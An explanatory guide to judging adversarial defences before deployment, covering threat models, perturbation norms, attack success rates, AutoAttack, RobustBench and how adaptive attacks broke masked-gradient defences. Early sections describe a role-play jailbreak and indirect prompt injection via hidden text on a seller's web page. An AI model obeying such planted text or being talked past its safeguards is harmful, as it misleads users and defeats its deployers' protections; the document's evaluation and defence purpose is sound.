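# How to Measure Whether an Adversarial Defence Is Good Enough to Deploy

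## What must a deployer know about a defence?

An adversarial defence is any change to an AI system, or to the software around it, intended to make deliberate attacks on the system fail. By 2004 researchers had fooled the linear classifiers inside spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong, and they attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing defences properly. A deployer, meaning whoever must decide whether to put the defended system into service, faces the same difficulty.

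### Attacks on classifiers and on language models

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as photographs of lorries and photographs of birds. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong. In one demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision classifier misclassified signs that a driver would still have understood. More often the attack is digital. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes as each pixel of a picture changes, and then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. After some repetitions the classifier assigns the wrong label, though a person may see no difference between the original and altered pictures.

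An attack on a language model tries to influence what the model writes or does. To prevent misuse, developers train the model to refuse some requests and put filters around it. These defences are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Suppose a school's homework tutor may give hints but never a finished essay. If a pupil asks it to play a novelist whose hero reads a prize-winning essay aloud, and the tutor writes out the essay, the pupil has jailbroken it. Role-play of this sort is one of the standard techniques that Vassilev and colleagues list.

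Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel, and can mistake one for the other. For example, a shopping assistant might compare toasters by reading sellers' web pages. If one seller adds invisible text telling any AI reader to recommend its toaster over all others, the assistant may do so. This is called indirect prompt injection because a third party plants the text. The user is the victim here, unlike the pupil with the essay, who was the attacker.

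### The threat model

No defence withstands an attacker who can do anything. Someone with write access to the model's parameters can simply replace them. A claim about a defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of which attacker it is supposed to stop, and without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. They describe the attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to divide capabilities further, into access, permitted change and resources, because two tests often agree on everything except one of these. Here are two invented threat models, set out in five parts:

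| Part | Attack on an image classifier | Attack on the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A recommendation for one toaster |
| Knowledge | The whole model and its defence | A rough idea of how such assistants work |
| Access | A copy of the model to run at will | One web page that the assistant reads |
| Permitted change | Each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 | Any text on that page |
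| Resources | A few hundred computation steps per image | A week of rewriting the page |

An attacker's goal can be narrower than causing any wrong label. For example, someone attacking a malware detector wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite error. Two terms usually describe both the attacker's knowledge and access. A white-box attack has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attack sees only its outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists resource limits on the number of queries, computation and time, any of which can change a test's result.

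Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker even when a company keeps its model secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key becomes public. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, since an attacker can build a substitute model, find attacks that work on it, and use them against the hidden one. A defence that survives a white-box attacker should also survive a black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but surviving the black-box attacker doesn't prove that it would survive the white-box one.

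Success rates measured under different threat models do not belong in one ranking, because they measure different risks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a printed patch that degrades performance.

### How large is a small change?

For images, researchers usually state the permitted change as a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make as measured by a norm, an agreed measure of size. For example, an attacker might alter a picture with only three values by raising the first by 3, lowering the second by 4 and leaving the third alone. The size of this change is 4 under the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, and 5 under the L2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

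| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | How many values changed | 2 |
| l1 | The sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 7 |
| l2 | Straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squares | 5 |
| l∞ (l-infinity) | The largest change to any single value | 4 |

A digital colour image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers divide these by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of the original numbers at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, which is about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

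The choice of norm matters because a good result under one norm can leave a defence open to attacks permitted under another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image defences, uses limits of 8/255 under l∞ and 0.5 under l2 for the same photographs, which are 32 pixels square and contain 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. But the l2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by 127 steps out of 255, while the l∞ limit allows only 8, so neither limit covers all the changes the other permits.

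These budgets are small so that the right answer stays the same. For example, a bird with every pixel shifted by 3% is still a bird. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is a poor match for real threats. They defend testing against it because a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against someone with more freedom. This kind of limit makes little sense for text, since a person typing to a chatbot can type anything.

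### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt.

Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 700 after it. Its clean accuracy is 93% and its robust accuracy is 70%. The attack turned 230 of the 930 right answers into wrong ones, so the ASR is 230/930, or about 24.7%. In general, when ASR is measured over the images classified correctly before the attack, it equals 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy). The figures in this example are close to real ones. The top model in one RobustBench table in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%, which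 gives an ASR of 27.8%.

The other possible base is all 1,000 images. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses this base and counts every image whose predicted label the attack changes, including images the model had already misclassified. The 230 images count, as do any of the 70 already misclassified images that move to a different wrong label, so the ASR is between 23% and 30%. This ASR is guaranteed to equal one minus robust accuracy only if the model has perfect clean accuracy. Papers differ on which base they use, so "25% attack success" is ambiguous by several percentage points unless the base is stated.

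A model can also have a lower ASR because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Suppose a second model classifies 800 images correctly before the attack and 640 after. It is less accurate than the model above on both clean and attacked images, yet its ASR is 160/800, or 20%, which makes it look safer. This is a reason to ask for clean and robust accuracy whenever someone reports only an ASR.

For language models, ASR has a different base again, normally the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered, however many tries each one took. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points this out and examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score used the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second used a single response. If one try succeeds with probability p,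 at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request with a 1% chance per try gets through about 98% of the time in 392 tries. Much of the gap between 89% and 31% may come from the number of tries.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation, and no attack tries them all. One of the small photographs above has 3,072 values with up to 17 possible settings each, which gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 candidates. There is no general shortcut either, because computing the exact figure is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note.

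An attack searches that space for a perturbation that flips the label. If it finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. In the worked example, the 230 lost images are certainly not robust, but a better attack might still break some of the 700 that survived. If it broke another hundred, robust accuracy would drop to 60%, and no later experiment could raise it again. The measured 70% is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy for those images, and the ASR of 24.7% is a lower bound on a perfect attacker's success rate.

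How close an attack-based upper bound is to the true robust accuracy depends on how hard the tester searched for successful attacks, and especially on whether they tried adaptive attacks, designed using knowledge of the particular defence. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks when people submit them. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer on an input, but this bound is often well below the true robust accuracy.

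Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for failures, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

### What the deployer wants to know

A deployer must know how often attacks will succeed, what resources a successful attack will take, what harm will follow, and how much worse the defence will make the system for ordinary users. Robust accuracy helps estimate only the first of these, and only partly, because it averages over images that the tester chose. A real attacker may be free to pick the easiest image.

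Two defences with identical success rates can differ in how much effort it takes to break them. If a free script breaks one in a minute and a specialist needs three weeks to break the other, most deployers would prefer the second. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before deployment, even without any guarantee, can close off enough routes that an attack takes more effort than many would-be attackers will put in. They also warn that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck can do.

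Harm hardly appears in the standard figures. A missed stop sign and a bird labelled as a frog each count as one error.

The harm a defence does to ordinary users can matter more than anything else about it. If a service handles a million honest inputs for every hundred attacks, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points adds 20,000 mistakes to prevent at most a hundred. That may be worthwhile if the attacks are fraudulent payments, but not if they only mislabel holiday photographs. Carlini and colleagues conclude more generally that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are rare and do little harm. Language model safeguards also harm ordinary users when they over-refuse by blocking harmless requests.

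### Three tests to put to any score

Psychologists developed the idea of validity to help them measure things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim based on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for validity. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Three tests from this tradition are enough for a deployer to start with.

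A deployer must know whether the score measures the intended property. Anyone can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked, because the image has a known label. For a language model, a judge, often another model, must decide whether a response was harmful, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The average measured ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them. Judge errors also invalidate the upper-bound argument, since a judge can count failed attacks as successes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that they measured concrete kinds of harm validly but did much worse on kinds that depend on norms or context.

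A deployer must know whether the defence was tested against the attacks that matter. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that a test may capture "only an easily measurable subset" of its subject. For example, an l∞ score covers faint changes to every pixel but not stickers on road signs, and a set of jailbreak prompts leaves out attacks like the toaster page.

A deployer must know whether a test result predicts what happens in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent test prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. That rate would allow about 5,700 failures in a million requests. The bound also holds only for requests like those in the test, and Kaur found that the prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely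 as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. That may not be a flaw, because a test of attacks should look unlike everyday use. It is harder to establish whether the prompts look like real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

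## What do AutoAttack and RobustBench measure?

Most robust accuracy figures on RobustBench come from running AutoAttack's four attacks. Before AutoAttack, whoever proposed a defence usually also chose the attack and tuned it by hand, so the test could easily be weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed the tuning by using the same settings for every model. It recommends AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

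### Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which was already the most popular way to test a defence. PGD repeatedly changes a picture to increase a loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Under an l∞ limit, each step is

next x = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which moves any colour value outside the permitted range back to the edge of the range. Suppose a red value starts at 120 and may lie between 112 and 128. If the step size is 3 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

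The result depends heavily on the step size η. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations reported in a paper is a poor measure of how thoroughly the defence was tested.

Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. Each move adds three quarters of the newly computed step to one quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found hasn't risen since. After halving, it restarts from the picture with the highest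 loss so far.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six hand-set versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with distorted gradients, where an extremely large fixed step worked best.

### Why AutoAttack uses two losses

A classifier computes a score z for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. Its gradient is

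(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of p_i∇z_i over all the other classes i

If p_y is very close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term in this expression. The computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

This can happen without any gain in robustness. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 84%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the model's decision on any picture, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer stores it as 1.

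The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem. ("Logits" is another name for the scores.) Its formula is

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score)

Adding a constant to every score leaves both differences in DLR unchanged, and multiplying every score by a constant changes both by the same factor, which cancels. In the example, DLR is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −2/3 before the rescaling and −(300 − 100)/(300 − 0) = −2/3 after it. DLR is positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

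AutoAttack runs APGD first with cross-entropy, then with a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class t at a time. It does this for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The targeted loss is −(z_y − z_t) divided by the difference between the highest score and the average of the third and fourth highest. With the original DLR denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third, and the attack would again have no gradient to follow.

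### FAB and Square

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas APGD looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, and uses the gradients of the scores to move towards it. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes as well.

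Square makes random changes to square patches of the picture, checks the model's scores, and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per picture. Because Square doesn't use gradients, it can still succeed when a defence has hidden or distorted them.

### An image must survive all four

A test image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly and none of the four attacks finds a perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. To save time, RobustBench runs the attacks in order and gives each one only the images that have survived so far. An image that survives all four has been through 1,900 iterations of the gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries.

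This table shows the percentage accuracy of three defended models from Croce and Hein's study under each attack. All three classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Attack | Adversarial training (2018) | Neural level sets (2019) | k-winners-take-all (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
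| APGD, DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Defence authors' own test | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the neural level sets model's accuracy because, as noted above, almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image. Square was the most effective attack on that model, but the combined accuracy is lower still because other attacks broke some images that Square missed. Averaging accuracy over the four attacks would have given k-winners-take-all 43%, more than double the combined figure.

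Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences (those without randomness). For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. One model for recognising handwritten digits went from 64.25% to zero. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, which may explain a few small differences but not the large ones.

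They also tested randomised defences, adapting the attacks to average over the randomness. All nine results fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The re-evaluation changed which defences looked best. Several that had been presented as the most robust to date scored below the 2018 model in the table, by Madry and colleagues. That model used adversarial training, which alters the training images with PGD and trains the model to label them correctly. Nearly all the leading defences since then have been variations on this method.

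### RobustBench's tasks

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack results. Its CIFAR-10 rankings use the l∞ and l2 budgets described earlier. Its l∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each combination of dataset and budget has its own ranking, and a model's place can change with the budget.

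Other tracks measure accuracy on common corruptions, such as fog, blur and digital noise. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so the score is an average over corruption types and severity levels, whereas the attack tracks count the worst result found for each image.

A model that resists adversarial attacks may still do badly in fog. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an undefended model classified 74.4% of heavily fogged pictures correctly, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions, but the average can hide a poor result on one of them, so a deployer who cares about one condition should check the result for that condition.

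### Which defences it excludes

A fixed set of attacks cannot test every defence fairly, so Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero. A defence can cause this by rounding every colour value to one of a few levels, so that a tiny change to the picture usually has no effect on the model. Gradient-based attacks then fail, whether or not the model is robust.

They also exclude models that use randomness when classifying. Such a model may produce different outputs for the same picture, which makes its gradients noisy and means that robust accuracy has no single definition. Finally, they exclude models that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it, because computing gradients through that process takes a great deal of computation or is very difficult.

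The RobustBench paper argues that defences which break the leaderboard's rules often just make attacks harder to run, though it makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees. It acknowledges that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard. For example, a deployer considering a randomised filter won't find it there, and can't treat its absence as evidence for or against it.

Anyone proposing an entry must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a model they haven't received, but they mark it as unverified.

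### How stronger attacks change the scores

The leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced. It ranks models by the second figure. Outside researchers can submit results from their own attacks, including adaptive ones.

AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. Square has less information than those attacks and should not do better, so this suggests something is wrong with the gradients. The k-winners-take-all model prompted the rule. When Croce and colleagues ran Square 30 times instead of once, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

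Some corrections have affected entries near the top. MeanSparse, a component that developers can add to a trained model, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. Then someone ran APGD using a smooth approximation of the component to compute gradients, and the figure dropped to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. An apparent gain from 42.67% to 44.78% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard also disappeared, with robust accuracy falling to 42.25%.

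A stable neural ODE defence seemed to raise the score of the model it was built on from 66.58% to 71.28%. The defended model's score fell to 64.20% when evaluators reused perturbations made for the original model. The leaderboard flags that entry as potentially unreliable but doesn't flag the MeanSparse entries, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack alone is not much to rely on either.

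### The model zoo

RobustBench also includes a model zoo, a collection of more than 80 defended models that anyone can load with two lines of code. One purpose is to let researchers test new attacks on many models. They had often used the same two defended models, and could end up with attacks that worked well on those two and poorly on others. A deployer can load a candidate model from the zoo and test it on their own images, under their own threat model.

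Croce and colleagues used RobustBench to look for side effects of robust training. They measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Models defended against l∞ attacks were mostly underconfident, with an average gap of 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an undefended model. Rescaling the confidence scores removed much of the difference, but not all of it. Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer under l∞ attacks. A deployer who uses the model's confidence to decide which cases a person should check, or who cares about one class above the rest, would need to test for these problems.

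### How the scores have grown

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l∞ attacks had 63 entries in 2021 and now has 98. In the same period, the CIFAR-100 leaderboard went from 14 to 38, and ImageNet from 6 to 30. The table below shows selected CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench as of April 2026. WideResNet is a common type of image classifier. The first number in each WideResNet name is the network's depth in layers, and the second multiplies its width.

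| Year | Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | about 46 million | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 92.23% | 66.56% |
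| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two approximate sizes are estimates based on other versions of the same architecture. Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, and by about 8 over the next four years. Clean accuracy also rose, so the later gains in robustness didn't come from giving up more of it. Much of the improvement came from extra training data, lately tens or hundreds of millions of pictures made by image generators.

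Robust accuracy varies widely across the other tasks. The top CIFAR-10 model under l2 has a clean accuracy of 95.54% and a robust accuracy of 84.97%. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 75.22% and 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the highest AutoAttack result on ImageNet as 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. That ImageNet model uses MeanSparse, so its AutoAttack result may be too high for the same reason as the figures above.

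Bunzel also found that the newest models on these leaderboards date from 2024, so the leaderboards no longer include all the best results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, using a vision transformer about as large as the biggest WideResNets. Both figures are higher than the top entry's, but the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

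The clean accuracy column can understate how much accuracy a defence loses. The undefended model on the leaderboard is only 1.1 points more accurate than the top defended one, but it is a small, old model. The best undefended model that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%, so the top defended model is 5.8 points less accurate and would make 58,000 more mistakes in a million similar pictures. When models of the same architecture are compared, the defended ones are less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under l∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though these averages include many older defences. A deployer should compare the defended model with whatever they would otherwise have used.

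### How far more compute could take the scores

Better scores have generally come with larger models and longer training. To see how far this could go, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They found that the best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew roughly as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times as much compute would take a model from 70% to about 71.6%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute.

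That estimate may be too pessimistic for other training methods. When Wu and colleagues trained their large transformer for 10,000 passes instead of 2,000, robust accuracy rose from 72.17% to 74.97%. Based on the curve, five times the compute would have added about 1.2 points, less than half the actual gain.

The current top entry on RobustBench comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and varied the quality of the pictures too. They then fitted the loss L with a formula of the form

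L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. A larger model reduces the first term and more data reduces the second. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. In their version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

The formula suggested that the previous record holders had used too large a model and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training the 79-million-parameter model in the table above with the same compute. It beat the previous 267-million-parameter model by 0.9 points. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which is useful to a deployer.

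But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, several hundred million times the compute used for the top entry. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. The exact figure deserves little confidence, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the models trained for the study and covers only one family of architectures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports much faster gains, with average attack success falling by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, that average mostly covers random noise, masks and corrupted pictures, which are much easier to withstand than perturbations optimised against the model.

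To find out why scores might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify them. For 727, too few of the four chose the original label for it to still count as correct. Some of these pictures no longer showed anything recognisable, and others clearly showed something other than their label, such as a picture labelled "horse" that people no longer saw as a horse.

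If people classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. So the usual assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves the right answer unchanged fails for about 7% of the test set. Removing those pictures raises the top model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it still gets about one valid picture in five wrong. These numbers are rough because there were only three human participants, all of them authors or colleagues.

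### What a leaderboard entry claims

The 73.71% figure describes one trained model on one set of pictures, and is not the chance that the model will withstand an attack. Retraining the model or changing the software around it could change the result. Even for new pictures of the same kind, a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, which is more than the gap between the top two entries. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

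The top entry's claim covers one particular trained WideResNet-94-16, tested on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The model correctly classifies 93.68% of the unaltered images. It stays correct on at most 73.71% of all the images when an attacker with full access to the model may change every colour value by up to 8/255 to cause any wrong label. The 73.71% is the share it still classified correctly under AutoAttack at its fixed settings, and no other attack reported to RobustBench by April 2026 had lowered that figure.

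## When does a high score only mean that the attack was weak?

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the score can be the same in both cases. A common cause of misleadingly high scores is gradient masking, in which the defence hides or distorts the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks fail even though small changes to the input could still fool the model. The neural level sets model described earlier had this problem.

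### A classifier with a single input

Suppose a camera measures a scene's average brightness x on a scale from 0 to 100, computes a score s(x) = x − 50, and labels the scene "day" if the score is zero or more and "night" otherwise. One daytime scene has a brightness of 53, and the attacker may change the brightness by up to 5. The slope of the score is 1 everywhere, so an attacker who follows the slope will darken the picture, and the label changes as soon as x drops below 50.

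A defence could now round the score down to a whole number. The camera would give the same answer as before for every picture, because x − 50 rounds down to a negative number exactly when x is below 50. But the rounded score is flat between jumps, so its slope there is zero. Projected gradient descent multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so the attack never leaves 53. The tester records the picture as robust, though a brightness of 49 is within the budget and still fools the camera.

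An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it from a private copy of the model, which restores the slope of 1. The attacker can also compare two points further apart. The score is 4 at brightness 54 and 2 at brightness 52, which gives a slope of (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Even random guessing works, because the camera labels a fifth of the permitted range "night", so at least one of ten guesses will land there about 89% of the time.

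### How two re-evaluations exposed the problem

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each one broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

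One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, a conversion that has no useful slope. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding had made the model less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to improve its robustness much. The original paper already included a sign that its white-box attack was weak, since perturbations made for a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the supposedly stronger white-box attack had.

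Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. About a third of the 2018 defences had been tested this way, and by 2020 nearly all new ones were. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined 13 recent defences and broke all of them. Many researchers had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence's code took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result. These operations cancel on paper, but in computer arithmetic they made the gradients unstable, and removing them allowed an attack to succeed.

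Repeated runs of Square cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 7.40%, which was still far too high an estimate of its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues cut it to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, which smooths out the jumps in the model's scores.

Another of the 13 defences tried to detect attacks by checking whether the model was unusually confident or unusually close to giving a different answer. Standard attacks tend to cause one or the other. The original paper reported that the defence caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then altered pictures so that their scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the defence caught none of them.

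"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" describes successful attacks on 13 defences and concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13. The defences were chosen to cover a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence would fail. But the statement "we tested an adaptive attack" is not enough, and a deployer should ask how the attack was fitted to the defence.

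### Randomised and purifying defences

RobustBench leaves out randomised defences partly because their gradients are noisy. The usual remedy is to average over n random draws:

gradient of the expected loss ≈ (1/n) × the sum of the gradients for n random draws

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed resizing each picture by a random amount and reported that the model still classified 32.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack tested. It dismissed an attack over many more random resizings as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and accuracy fell to zero.

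Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the model got the altered picture wrong in all ten tries. A model that gets a picture wrong on 80% of tries has only an 11% chance of getting it wrong all ten times, but it is almost certain to get it wrong at least once. An attacker who can resubmit the picture needs only one mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that got even unaltered test pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same picture until the classifier got it wrong.

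Other defences try to purify the input by removing the perturbation before classification. PixelDefend used an image generator to replace each picture with a similar but more typical one. Its developers reported 46% accuracy and thought an attack on the whole system was ruled out, because gradients tend to vanish in such a long computation. Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier as normal but computed the gradient as if it had returned the picture unchanged, which is roughly true of a purifier that makes only small changes. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

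This approximation worked less well against Defense-GAN, a similar purifier for handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues also showed that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness, so the remaining 55% accuracy came from imperfections in the purifier. It is hard to know whether a better attack could overcome those imperfections too.

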